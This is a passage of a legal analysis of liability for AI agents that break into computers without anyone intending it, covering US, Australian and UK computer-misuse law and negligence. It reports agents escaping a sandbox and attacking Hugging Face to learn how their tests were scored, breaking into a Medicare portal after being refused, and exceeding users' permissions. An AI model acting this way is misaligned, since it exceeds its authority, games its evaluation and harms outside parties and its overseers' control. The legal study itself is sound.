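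Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing anything down, so he made it check whether a computer already had a copy. But he worried that programmers would defeat it by making their computers falsely signal that they had one, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer. After he released it on 2 November, copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

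A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version of the offence had required knowledge of both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" and put the word only before the access. The court concluded that Morris was guilty if he meant to enter the computers, whatever he expected to happen next.

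The same history shows that Congress raised the standard to intentional access because it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" entry, such as that of someone who stumbles into another person's files. The present (a)(5)(C) offence follows the same pattern. It holds a person responsible for all the damage that follows from a break-in, even if they did not intend it, but only if they meant to get in.

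Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that permission to use some computers on a network is not permission to enter others, and that he had not used the faulty programs for anything like their intended function. That reasoning weakens the defence in the fitness-class case, because it suggests that a missing check does not grant permission. But it is uncertain whether it would still persuade a court after *Van Buren*.

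### Does the recklessness offence fit?

After the disclosures of July 2026, several law firms looked for a part of the Act that might apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr client alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) chose (a)(5)(B). They argue that OpenAI may have recklessly disregarded a known risk when it ran a highly capable model, told it to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted link to the internet. They call this a plausible theory of liability.

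The theory misapplies the offence, which covers someone who enters a computer on purpose and is reckless about the damage. An example is a person who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity, ignores what might go wrong and crashes the appointment system. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether their agents would enter somebody else's computer, but the Act has no offence of recklessly allowing an intrusion.

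*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour, and asks whether that makes the company criminally reckless. The prediction may well mean that people at OpenAI understood the risk. But even if a prosecutor proved recklessness beyond doubt, they would still have to show that somebody intended the entry.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases. In *Morris*, a worm caused damage without further direction from its author. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim under the Act to go ahead after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. Both show that a defendant can be liable for damage that nobody wanted. But Porsche meant to send its update to the car, and Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. Neither defendant's program entered a system that the defendant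 wanted it to stay out of. *Bowen* is also weak authority, because the court decided only that the owner had adequately alleged intent, not that Porsche had it.

Older cases offer little more help, because before AI agents lawyers had little reason to consider someone who broke into a computer without knowing it. In 2003 the law professor Orin Kerr wrote that most laws against unauthorised access require defendants to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack permission. Until then, defendants had disputed their state of mind only when charged with offences that also required damage. They admitted knowing that they had broken in but denied wanting to cause the damage.

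One way to try to rescue the theory is to argue wilful blindness, as Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, suggests. That doctrine might catch a company that refuses to look at what its agents do. But it substitutes for knowledge, and for these offences Congress changed the requirement from knowledge to intention. A defence lawyer would quote the committee report that explained the change.

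The other way is to count the agent's purpose as the company's. Patrice observes that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems on purpose. This would supply the missing intention only if a court accepted that software can have intentions and that this one belongs to OpenAI. Gervais and Nay, scholars who propose treating an agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, would not extend that to criminal law. A court could not easily separate civil from criminal cases under this Act, because the federal appeals court for the western states has held that its words mean the same in both. If OpenAI "intended" the access in a suit by Hugging Face to recover its costs, it would also have intended it in a prosecution seeking prison for a manager or a fine for the company.

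### Was Hugging Face another Morris worm?

Schneier makes a simpler case for prosecution, asking why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Act and how its conduct differs from that of Morris, whose worm was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

The comparison between Morris and OpenAI has a lot in its favour. Both programs existed to exploit weaknesses in software, and both did far more than their makers wanted. Both makers also took precautions that failed, Morris with his check for existing copies and OpenAI with its sandbox. Morris was a student working more or less alone, while OpenAI had a security team, two months of warning signs and an outage on 4 July that exposed a compromised server. If a court could convict Morris, letting OpenAI go seems unfair. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also treats the two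 events as accidents of the same kind, but concludes that institutions should prepare better.

But Morris deliberately released his worm onto the internet, using a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. He chose how it would break into other computers, and it entered them as he had designed it to. Only the number of copies surprised him. OpenAI, on the other hand, built a sandbox to keep its agents away from other people's computers. Neither Morris nor OpenAI intended the damage, but Morris did intend the access, which is what must be intentional under the Act.

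A closer parallel would be a student who keeps a worm on a closed network, finds that it has taken over a server there, spends two days repairing the gaps and then restarts the worm. Most people would call the student careless, and some would call the restart reckless. But if the worm then got out, the student would not have committed a crime under the Act unless they had been more or less certain that it would. A commenter on Schneier's post reached much the same conclusion and called it a gap in the law.

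One of Anthropic's test intrusions fits the exclusion even better. Its model was told to break into a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name. Somebody did want a break-in, but only into a computer built for the purpose, so this is a clear example of what Congress could have meant by "mistaken" entry.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important decision so far on agents and the Act involves Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and its optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if the agent had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it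 do so.

Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's. A customer could let the Assistant into an account, but once Amazon withdrew its permission, Perplexity had no right to access the account.

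On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had permission to access Amazon's computers, because they thought it had probably never accessed them. They reasoned that the offence applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The question was therefore whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's system. The judges thought it had not, because the user's browser did all the communicating with Amazon, while Perplexity received screenshots and returned advice. In their view, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

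The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They also worried that, under Amazon's argument, ordinary shoppers who had asked for the Assistant's help might be guilty of aiding a break-in by Perplexity.

The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It concerns a temporary order, so the judges assessed only how likely Amazon was to win. It covers the federal Act and California's similar statute, and the judges did not address whether Perplexity could be liable in contract or tort. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They also declined to decide whether a company might, on other facts, control its agent so closely that the company itself gained access.

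### Who accesses when no user sends the agent in?

Under this reasoning, an agent that breaks in on its own cannot be the one who accesses the computer, so the next candidate is the user. In the fitness-class case, that would be Andrew, who asked the agent to move him up the waiting list. But the court had in mind a user who wants each thing the agent does, such as finding a product and buying it. Andrew did not know that the agent would cancel a stranger's place until afterward. A user who is told by the agent in advance and replies "go ahead" would be at much greater legal risk.

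Alston & Bird suggests that when instructions are as vague as Andrew's, a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to satisfy the Act's mental requirement. That seems too generous to prosecutors, because foreseeability is a test for carelessness and Congress excluded careless access.

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI was itself the user. It is also much easier to connect OpenAI with the access than Perplexity, because OpenAI's agents ran on its own systems and did not go through a customer's browser. In the Hugging Face case, they went through another company's hijacked sandbox. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* and Ropes & Gray both warn developers that a company whose servers communicate directly with a website may not get the same result as Perplexity. This matters commercially because many agents run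 on their developer's servers rather than the customer's laptop.

Cooley also says that an agent with greater autonomy could still give rise to liability. But the judges referred to the company's control over the agent, and control tends to shrink as autonomy grows. A company that directs every click might count as accessing the website, while one that has lost track of 700 agents has very little control over them. If courts make control the test, the most dangerous agents will be the hardest to attribute to anyone, a result the judges are unlikely to have wanted.

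They need not make it the test. Nobody in *Morris* argued that the worm, rather than Morris, had accessed the computers, although he could not control it after releasing it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court that decided the Amazon case held a company liable for messages that its automated promotion had sent through Facebook. A court could easily say that whoever starts a program accesses the computers it enters.

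Even if a court finds that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, it must then ask whether OpenAI did so intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. There is no offence if the judge finds either that OpenAI never accessed Hugging Face or that it did so by accident.

A developer could become liable once it knows about the break-in. Power Ventures was liable because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. If a victim tells a developer that its agents are inside the victim's network and the developer leaves them running, it becomes hard to call the access accidental. The same goes for an engineer who watches an agent leave its sandbox and lets it continue to see what happens. OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June, but as far as the published record shows, they had seen agents moving only through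 OpenAI's own network, where the company decides what access is allowed.

### When victims can sue

A victim of a violation can sue the violator for compensation or ask a court to order them to stop. A company like Hugging Face would usually qualify to sue by showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and could then recover only economic damages. It must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

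The main obstacle to a civil suit is that the victim must prove an intentional entry, as a prosecutor would, though under an easier standard of proof. Section 1030(g) also bars suits under the Act for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software, so a victim who says that OpenAI built a bad sandbox or trained a model badly has to bring that claim under some other law.

An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the intrusion at the end of September (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The group may have other grounds, but it could use section 1030(g) only if it suffered damage or loss itself.

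California's own computer crime statute is slightly more promising. It covers a person who causes access as well as one who gains it, and it requires knowledge instead of intention. OpenAI caused the access in the ordinary sense of the word. In the Amazon case, the judges thought the state claim would fail along with the federal one because the user was still the person accessing the site, but that reasoning does not help a company with no separate user. The company must still have acted "knowingly", and the doctrine of wilful blindness does fit that requirement.

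### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, before the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Cohen and colleagues quote section 4, which directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. That includes people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

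The order creates no new claims and does not widen the Act, as Alston & Bird points out. It may make a prosecution more likely, but conduct that was legal in May would still have been legal in July. Cohen and colleagues overstate what a president can do when they argue that the order and the summer's intrusions together could expose companies that test agents with reduced safeguards to new criminal and civil liability.

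The wording does not fit unplanned intrusions well either. It is aimed at people who use AI to break the law, but OpenAI was using its agents to take a test. The part about agents also requires an unlawful use of the data, but as far as anyone knows, the agents sought Hugging Face's data to get a better score. As of late July, Alston & Bird knew of no decision on criminal liability for a hack an AI agent carried out by itself.

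### Australia and the Medicare portal

After the Medicare break-in became public, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". The prime minister promised legal consequences. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) also quotes a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, who was much more cautious. He gave the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant example, but said AI agents were "a poor fit" for it.

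A person commits the offence in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code by causing unauthorised access to restricted data, intending to cause the access and knowing it is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system protects it. That probably covers the non-public files the agent read, though not the statistics the portal offers to everyone.

The Australian offence avoids some of the difficulty in American law over who does the accessing, because causing the access is enough. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. An employee who sent the agent to research medical spending arguably did that. This also makes it easier to find the company guilty. The Code requires someone in the company to have carried out the physical act, and starting the agent could be that act.

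The prosecution would still have to prove a state of mind. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the break-in for about eight weeks, so no employee can have intended it or known that the access was unauthorised. The prosecution's best chance would be to attribute intention and knowledge to the company through its corporate culture, and it would need evidence that the company tolerated this sort of behaviour before June.

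*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, also mentions section 477.2, which covers unauthorised modification of data. Under that section, recklessness about the harm the change causes is enough, but the person must still know that the change is unauthorised. In any case, the Medicare agent is only known to have read files.

### The United Kingdom

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 works in a similar way. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Starting an agent causes a computer to perform a function. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a user who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if they did not expect the target it chose. A company that wants its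 agents to attack only its own test machines does not intend any unauthorised access.

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the person intends the impairment or is reckless about it. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, is a more serious offence covering acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security. Its maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases. An agent that disables a power grid could cause the kind of damage section 3ZA covers, but both sections require the person to know that the act is unauthorised, so the company would escape liability unless someone there knew what the agent was doing.

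The UK's AI Security Institute might have been a test case for these rules, because its staff deliberately gave internet access to the agent that invented online identities. But nothing published suggests that the staff knew what the agent was doing.

Victims cannot sue for a breach of the British Act or the Australian Code, so they have to rely on other civil claims. Legislators in all three countries provided for intruders who misjudge the harm they will do, but not for someone who starts a program without ever intending it to break in.

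| Offence | State of mind about the entry or act | State of mind about the harm | Likely result when nobody planned the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intention to access | None | Not guilty, unless someone meant the agent to get in |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(A): damage by sending code | Knowledge of sending the code or command | Intention | Not guilty |
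| US, section 1030(a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intention to access | Recklessness | Not guilty, even if running the agent was reckless |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intention to access | None | Not guilty; *Morris* differs because he meant his worm to get in |
| California Penal Code, section 502: accessing or causing access | Knowledge | None | Probably not guilty, but wilful blindness could change that |
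| Australia, section 478.1: restricted data | Intention to cause access and knowledge that it is unauthorised | None | Probably not guilty, unless the company's culture supplies the state of mind |
| Australia, section 477.2: modifying data | Knowledge that the change is unauthorised | Recklessness | Probably not guilty, with the same exception |
| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intention to secure access and knowledge that it is unauthorised | None | Not guilty |
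| UK, sections 3 and 3ZA: impairment and serious damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness | Not guilty, unless someone knew what the agent was doing and let it continue |

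## Can victims win a negligence claim, and how is the loss divided along the chain?

Victims who cannot prove that anyone meant an agent to break in can still sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that type of loss. They have to show that each point is more likely true than not.

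In the vaccine example, a wholesaler's agent altered a booking on a haulage company's unprotected page, and a clinic's vaccines spoiled. Suppose the clinic had bought its vaccines from another supplier but used the same haulage company. It has no contract with the wholesaler or the model's developer. Its contract with the haulage company limits compensation to a small sum, as such contracts often do, so it sues the wholesaler and the developer for negligence.

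Few courts have decided cases like this. For English law, the best guide is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Six barristers drafted it with advice from a wider group of experts, including Whittaker. It does not bind any court, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The taskforce concludes that English law can deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about American tort law, though he wants some adjustments.

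### Who owes a duty of care

Herbosch finds that developers owe two main duties, to build reliable software and to tell customers how to use it reliably. A deployer's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient, or from creating a risk of physical harm, not merely from running an agent. The clinic has no relationship with the wholesaler, so it would argue that tampering with refrigerated deliveries puts other people's goods in physical danger. California starts from a rule more generous to victims, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care".

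In England, the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to negligence claims than the developer of a specialised tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Legal Statement, gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe a duty to patients if it should have known that the tool makes harmful errors which radiologists would struggle to spot. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any one was foreseeable.

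The taskforce also suggests that a company is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it sends out updates to fix risks. That seems to reward companies for leaving known faults alone, but A&O Shearman's lawyers think companies have a stronger incentive to fix them, since failing to do so may be careless and makes a claim more likely.

### How much care is enough

In Herbosch's view, developers should test how well an agent does its intended job, warn deployers about its errors, keep accurate logs and limit its autonomy where mistakes would be serious. They need not build agents that never fail. Deployers should choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it, which can mean checking every action, only the notable ones or the results in general.

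People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they start to ignore warnings that come too often. Herbosch would therefore relax the standard slightly for people who monitor routine work. Where nobody can supervise the agent effectively, he looks at the decision to use it and keep using it. In the vaccine case, the clinic's best argument is probably that the wholesaler's agents did not need the power to change anything on another company's website, because their task was to find out where parcels were.

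Herbosch measures care with the Learned Hand test, named after the American judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the wholesaler could require a person to approve any change to another company's records. This would cost $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 4 per cent of $1,000,000, or $40,000 a year, so omitting the step would be careless. If the step cost $60,000 a year, omitting it would be reasonable, and the clinic would bear its own loss. The probabilities are the weak point of this calculation, because developers publish incidents but seldom say how many runs went well, so both sides would have to guess.

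Herbosch argues that courts should hold well-informed deployers to a stricter standard, close to liability without fault. On that view, the developer's published warning that its agents work around refusals strengthens the claim against the wholesaler and gives the developer some protection. But he does not want developers to put more effort into shifting blame to deployers than into reducing harm, and he notes that too many warnings make people less careful. The wholesaler's internal AI policies may also count against it, because claimants may cite a company's policies as evidence of the care it should have taken, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

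### Which harms are foreseeable

Defendants often argue that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do. Herbosch replies that the law requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also treats foreseeability as the central difficulty, because companies say they cannot know how their systems reached a harmful decision. According to Yiheng Yao of Stanford, Lior answers that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is.

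Part of Herbosch's argument quickly became outdated. He reasoned that AI systems do specific tasks, so the category of harm is obvious, such as a diagnostic tool misreading a scan or a self-driving car crashing. He expected this to become less true as agents gained autonomy. The Medicare break-in was hardly an obvious risk of research on medical spending, but it helped establish a new category of harm, in which agents break in when a system refuses them.

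The taskforce says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes from this that a developer's exposure grows as its system needs less human input. The taskforce's position here is hard to reconcile with its more lenient view of general-purpose models, since the agents in the known intrusions ran on such models. The two views are consistent if foreseeing how a model will be used is separate from foreseeing how it will behave. The developer could not have foreseen that a medical wholesaler would use its model to track parcels, but it did foresee that the model might work around a refusal in any job a customer gave it. The clinic should therefore base its case on the model's behaviour.

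The taskforce published its statement two weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could not take the summer's disclosures into account. It does concede that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the existing rules.

### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 removes one version of the unpredictability defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

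The bill leaves every other defence intact, so a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The wholesaler could not argue to a California jury that it was not liable because the agent altered the booking by itself. It could argue that no reasonable wholesaler would have expected this, or that the haulage company should have protected its page. The foreseeability argument uses many of the same facts as the barred one, so the bill helps the clinic less than it might hope, and the clinic still has to prove that somebody was careless.

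The bill may matter most when a jury divides the fault. If jurors could assign 40 per cent of it to the agent, the clinic might lose 40 per cent of its compensation, because the agent has no money. The bill seems to rule this out, since an agent is not a legal person and blaming it amounts to the defence the bill forbids.

### Proving what would otherwise have happened

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Herbosch points out two obstacles. Well-built agents also make mistakes, so the victim of a badly built one cannot easily prove that a better one would have prevented the harm. A victim who argues that the deployer was careless to use an agent at all faces a similar problem, because a human employee might have made the same mistake.

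How hard it is to prove causation depends on which precaution the claimant says was missing. If the clinic argues that the wholesaler should have blocked its agents from changing outside records, causation is easy to prove, because the block would have stopped the agent from altering the booking. Causation is harder to prove if the complaint is that the developer should have trained the model better, because the clinic then has to estimate how a different model would have behaved.

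Experiments can help, such as the simulations the taskforce suggests, which compare different inputs or guardrails. OpenAI found that its commercial set-up made such attacks more than a hundred times less likely. In a case about a single agent, that would be strong evidence that the harm happened because safeguards were missing. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that even with the safeguards, a hundredth of them, or seven, would have attacked and one might have got in. Hugging Face could answer that the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing work.

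When a company has failed to keep records, English courts can draw inferences against it. Herbosch would go further and treat logging as part of a developer's and deployer's duty of care. The European Union proposed a directive that would have shifted some of the burden of proof to defendants, but has dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

Courts have also made exceptions to the ordinary test for causation:

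- **Material contribution to damage.** Several careless parties each add to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. In England it may be enough that a defendant's share was material. This would fit a server that crashes under traffic from several companies' agents. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.
- **Material increase in risk.** In *Fairchild* (2002), the limits of scientific knowledge made the ordinary test impossible to meet, and the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. English courts have used this only for personal injury.
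- **Loss of a chance.** Some American courts compensate patients for a reduced chance of recovery. If a precaution had a 40 per cent chance of saving $1,000,000 worth of vaccines, the ordinary test would give the clinic nothing, and this approach would give it $400,000. Courts mostly confine it to medical malpractice, and Herbosch suggests extending it.

### Why purely financial loss is often unrecoverable

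Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. In *Spartan Steel* (1972), workmen cut a cable and a factory lost power. The Court of Appeal in London awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the lost profit on four more batches that the factory could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not come from damage to anything the factory owned.

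The reason is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. A power cut can cause losses for every business on the network and for their suppliers and customers, and no contractor could insure against all of them. Businesses can also protect themselves by contract. American courts apply a similar rule. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage.

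The clinic can claim for its vaccines if it owned them when they spoiled. Another clinic, whose delivery arrived late because the lorry was in the wrong place, would probably recover nothing for its cancelled appointments.

This rule excludes much of the damage that agents have done so far. A court might well class Hugging Face's costs of responding to the intrusion as purely financial. Whether corrupted data counts as damaged property is also debatable. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore lose a negligence claim because its losses are financial. It could also lose under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers such costs but requires an intentional entry.

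An important exception covers people who reasonably rely on careless statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument that AB 316 now forbids in California. The taskforce likewise expects claimants in England to sue the business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it, rather than the model's developer.

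### When a later act breaks the causal link

In a chain of agents, each defendant can blame something that happened later, and an independent act that follows a defendant's carelessness can break the causal link and release the defendant. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's analogy with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals may misuse knives but is not generally liable when one does. Similarly, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its AI unless the system is obviously dangerous and lacks suitable safeguards, or the company could and should have stopped the misuse. A&O Shearman's lawyers doubt the analogy because misuse of an AI model can do much wider damage than misuse of a knife.

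The taskforce treats an agent's own act differently, though it accepts that the act resembles a human decision. If the act broke the causal link, there might be nobody left to sue, so the test is whether acts of that kind were foreseeable. Herbosch also expects intervening acts to matter little in American cases, because carelessness that enables someone else's carelessness can itself be a ground for liability.

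Under these rules, in a chain that crosses company boundaries, the causal link would probably hold if the wholesaler's agent passed on a false delivery time and another company's agent acted on it, because the message was there for others to use. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and hijacked an agent that read them, the criminal's decision might break the link. But this form of attack is well known, and a deployer that took no precautions against it could fall within the taskforce's exceptions. The wholesaler would probably have its best chance of escaping liability if the haulage company's dispatcher saw the altered booking, realised it was wrong and sent the lorry anyway. Herbosch cites English authority that a later person's gross negligence can release the earlier one.

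The hardest case is an outside agent that does something entirely different from what it was asked to do. Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks a tracking company's agent when a shipment will arrive, and that agent sells the shipment. The wholesaler would say that nobody expects a question about a shipment to lead to its sale. The clinic would describe what happened more broadly, as an agent exceeding its permissions.

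### Tracing a harm through many agents

Nobody can argue any of this without knowing which agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want investigators to be able to trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to its "root decision". They propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its owner's legal identity. Agents' actions would go into a log in which each entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that nobody could alter an old entry undetected. Standard logs would also record prompts, tool use and the state of the environment, and software would turn them into a graph of how the failure happened.

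With such records, the clinic's investigators could trace the altered booking to the agent that changed it, then to that agent's owner, then to the agent that assigned the work. That would lead them to the employee who asked about the late shipment and the manager who set the permissions. The employee's question, the earliest decision in the sequence, was harmless. A negligence claim requires careless decisions, and investigators cannot identify those from a graph.

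These are proposals for controlled markets of agents, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need developing. On today's internet, nobody has to register an agent's owner. Tracing is hard even inside one company, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. In a chain across several companies, each company would hold only part of the record and might have reason to keep it private.

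### Drift, tools and shared plans

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to judge responsibility from a log. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together in terms of plans that fit into one another. When a person works with an agent, the log can show where their plans diverged. Yao claims only that agents behave enough like partners for people to rely on them, not that they have real intentions. On this basis, Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, one of which has two forms.

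| Interaction | What happens | Yao's example | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drift | The agent adopts a new aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm, without any request from the user | The developer, through a defect claim |
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | A calculator or a search engine | The maker if the tool is defective, under ordinary product rules |
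| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal | The agent chooses the means | An agent commits its user to an expensive sponsorship | The developer or deployer, unless the user knowingly approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: the agent advises | The person carries out the advice | Lawyers file a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT invented | The professional who failed to check, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |

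The sponsorship case comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access does not authorise a five-figure commitment.

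To sort a case, Yao would have a court look at the particular harmful step and ask four things:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The case counts as collaborative planning if the step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, and as drift only if the agent pursued a new goal.

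On this test, drift is less common than talk of "rogue" agents suggests. The wholesaler's agent altered a booking to answer the employee's question. The agent in the fitness-class case cancelled a stranger's place to move its user up the list. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their tests. In each case, the agents used forbidden means to pursue a goal that somebody had set, so the user's approval and the limits set by the developer and deployer matter more than any change in the agent's aims.

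Yao would require developers to build in four safeguards: confirmation before high-risk acts, honest signals of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. A court can check for these features more easily than it can judge whether a model's behaviour was reasonable. Yao concedes that people may get used to approving requests without reading them. The companies most likely to be sued also control the logs, so Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against them.

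Yao has not tested the scheme against court decisions, and it fits one person working with one system better than a long chain. Tracking who delegated what to whom will be harder when there are many agents. The scheme also leaves open what happens when the company that should pay has no money.

### Dividing a $1,000,000 loss

Suppose a small tracking company supplied the agent that altered the booking, and has since gone bankrupt. The clinic's vaccines were worth $1,000,000. A court finds the wholesaler, as deployer, 50 per cent at fault, the developer 20 per cent and the tracking company 30 per cent. To keep the sums simple, this example treats the haulage company and the clinic as blameless. If the clinic had ignored an alarm as the vaccines warmed, the court could reduce the clinic's compensation to reflect its share of the fault.

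Under separate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The clinic gets $500,000 from the wholesaler and $200,000 from the developer, and loses the other $300,000.

Under joint liability, the clinic can recover the full $1,000,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. This is the usual rule in England when several parties are liable for the same damage. American states differ. California applies joint liability to financial and property losses but separate liability to pain and suffering.

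Joint liability protects the clinic, but somebody still has to absorb the bankrupt company's $300,000. If the wholesaler pays the clinic and can recover only the developer's own 20 per cent, it bears $800,000. A court can instead spread the missing share in proportion to fault. The remaining shares are 50 and 20, which add up to 70:

- The wholesaler pays $1,000,000 × 50/70, or about $714,000.
- The developer pays $1,000,000 × 20/70, or about $286,000.

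Contracts between the companies can change these figures completely and determine who pays in the end. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way companies in an AI supply chain allocate losses. These contracts cannot reduce what the clinic may claim, because the clinic did not agree to them.

| Arrangement | Wholesaler bears | Developer bears | Clinic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
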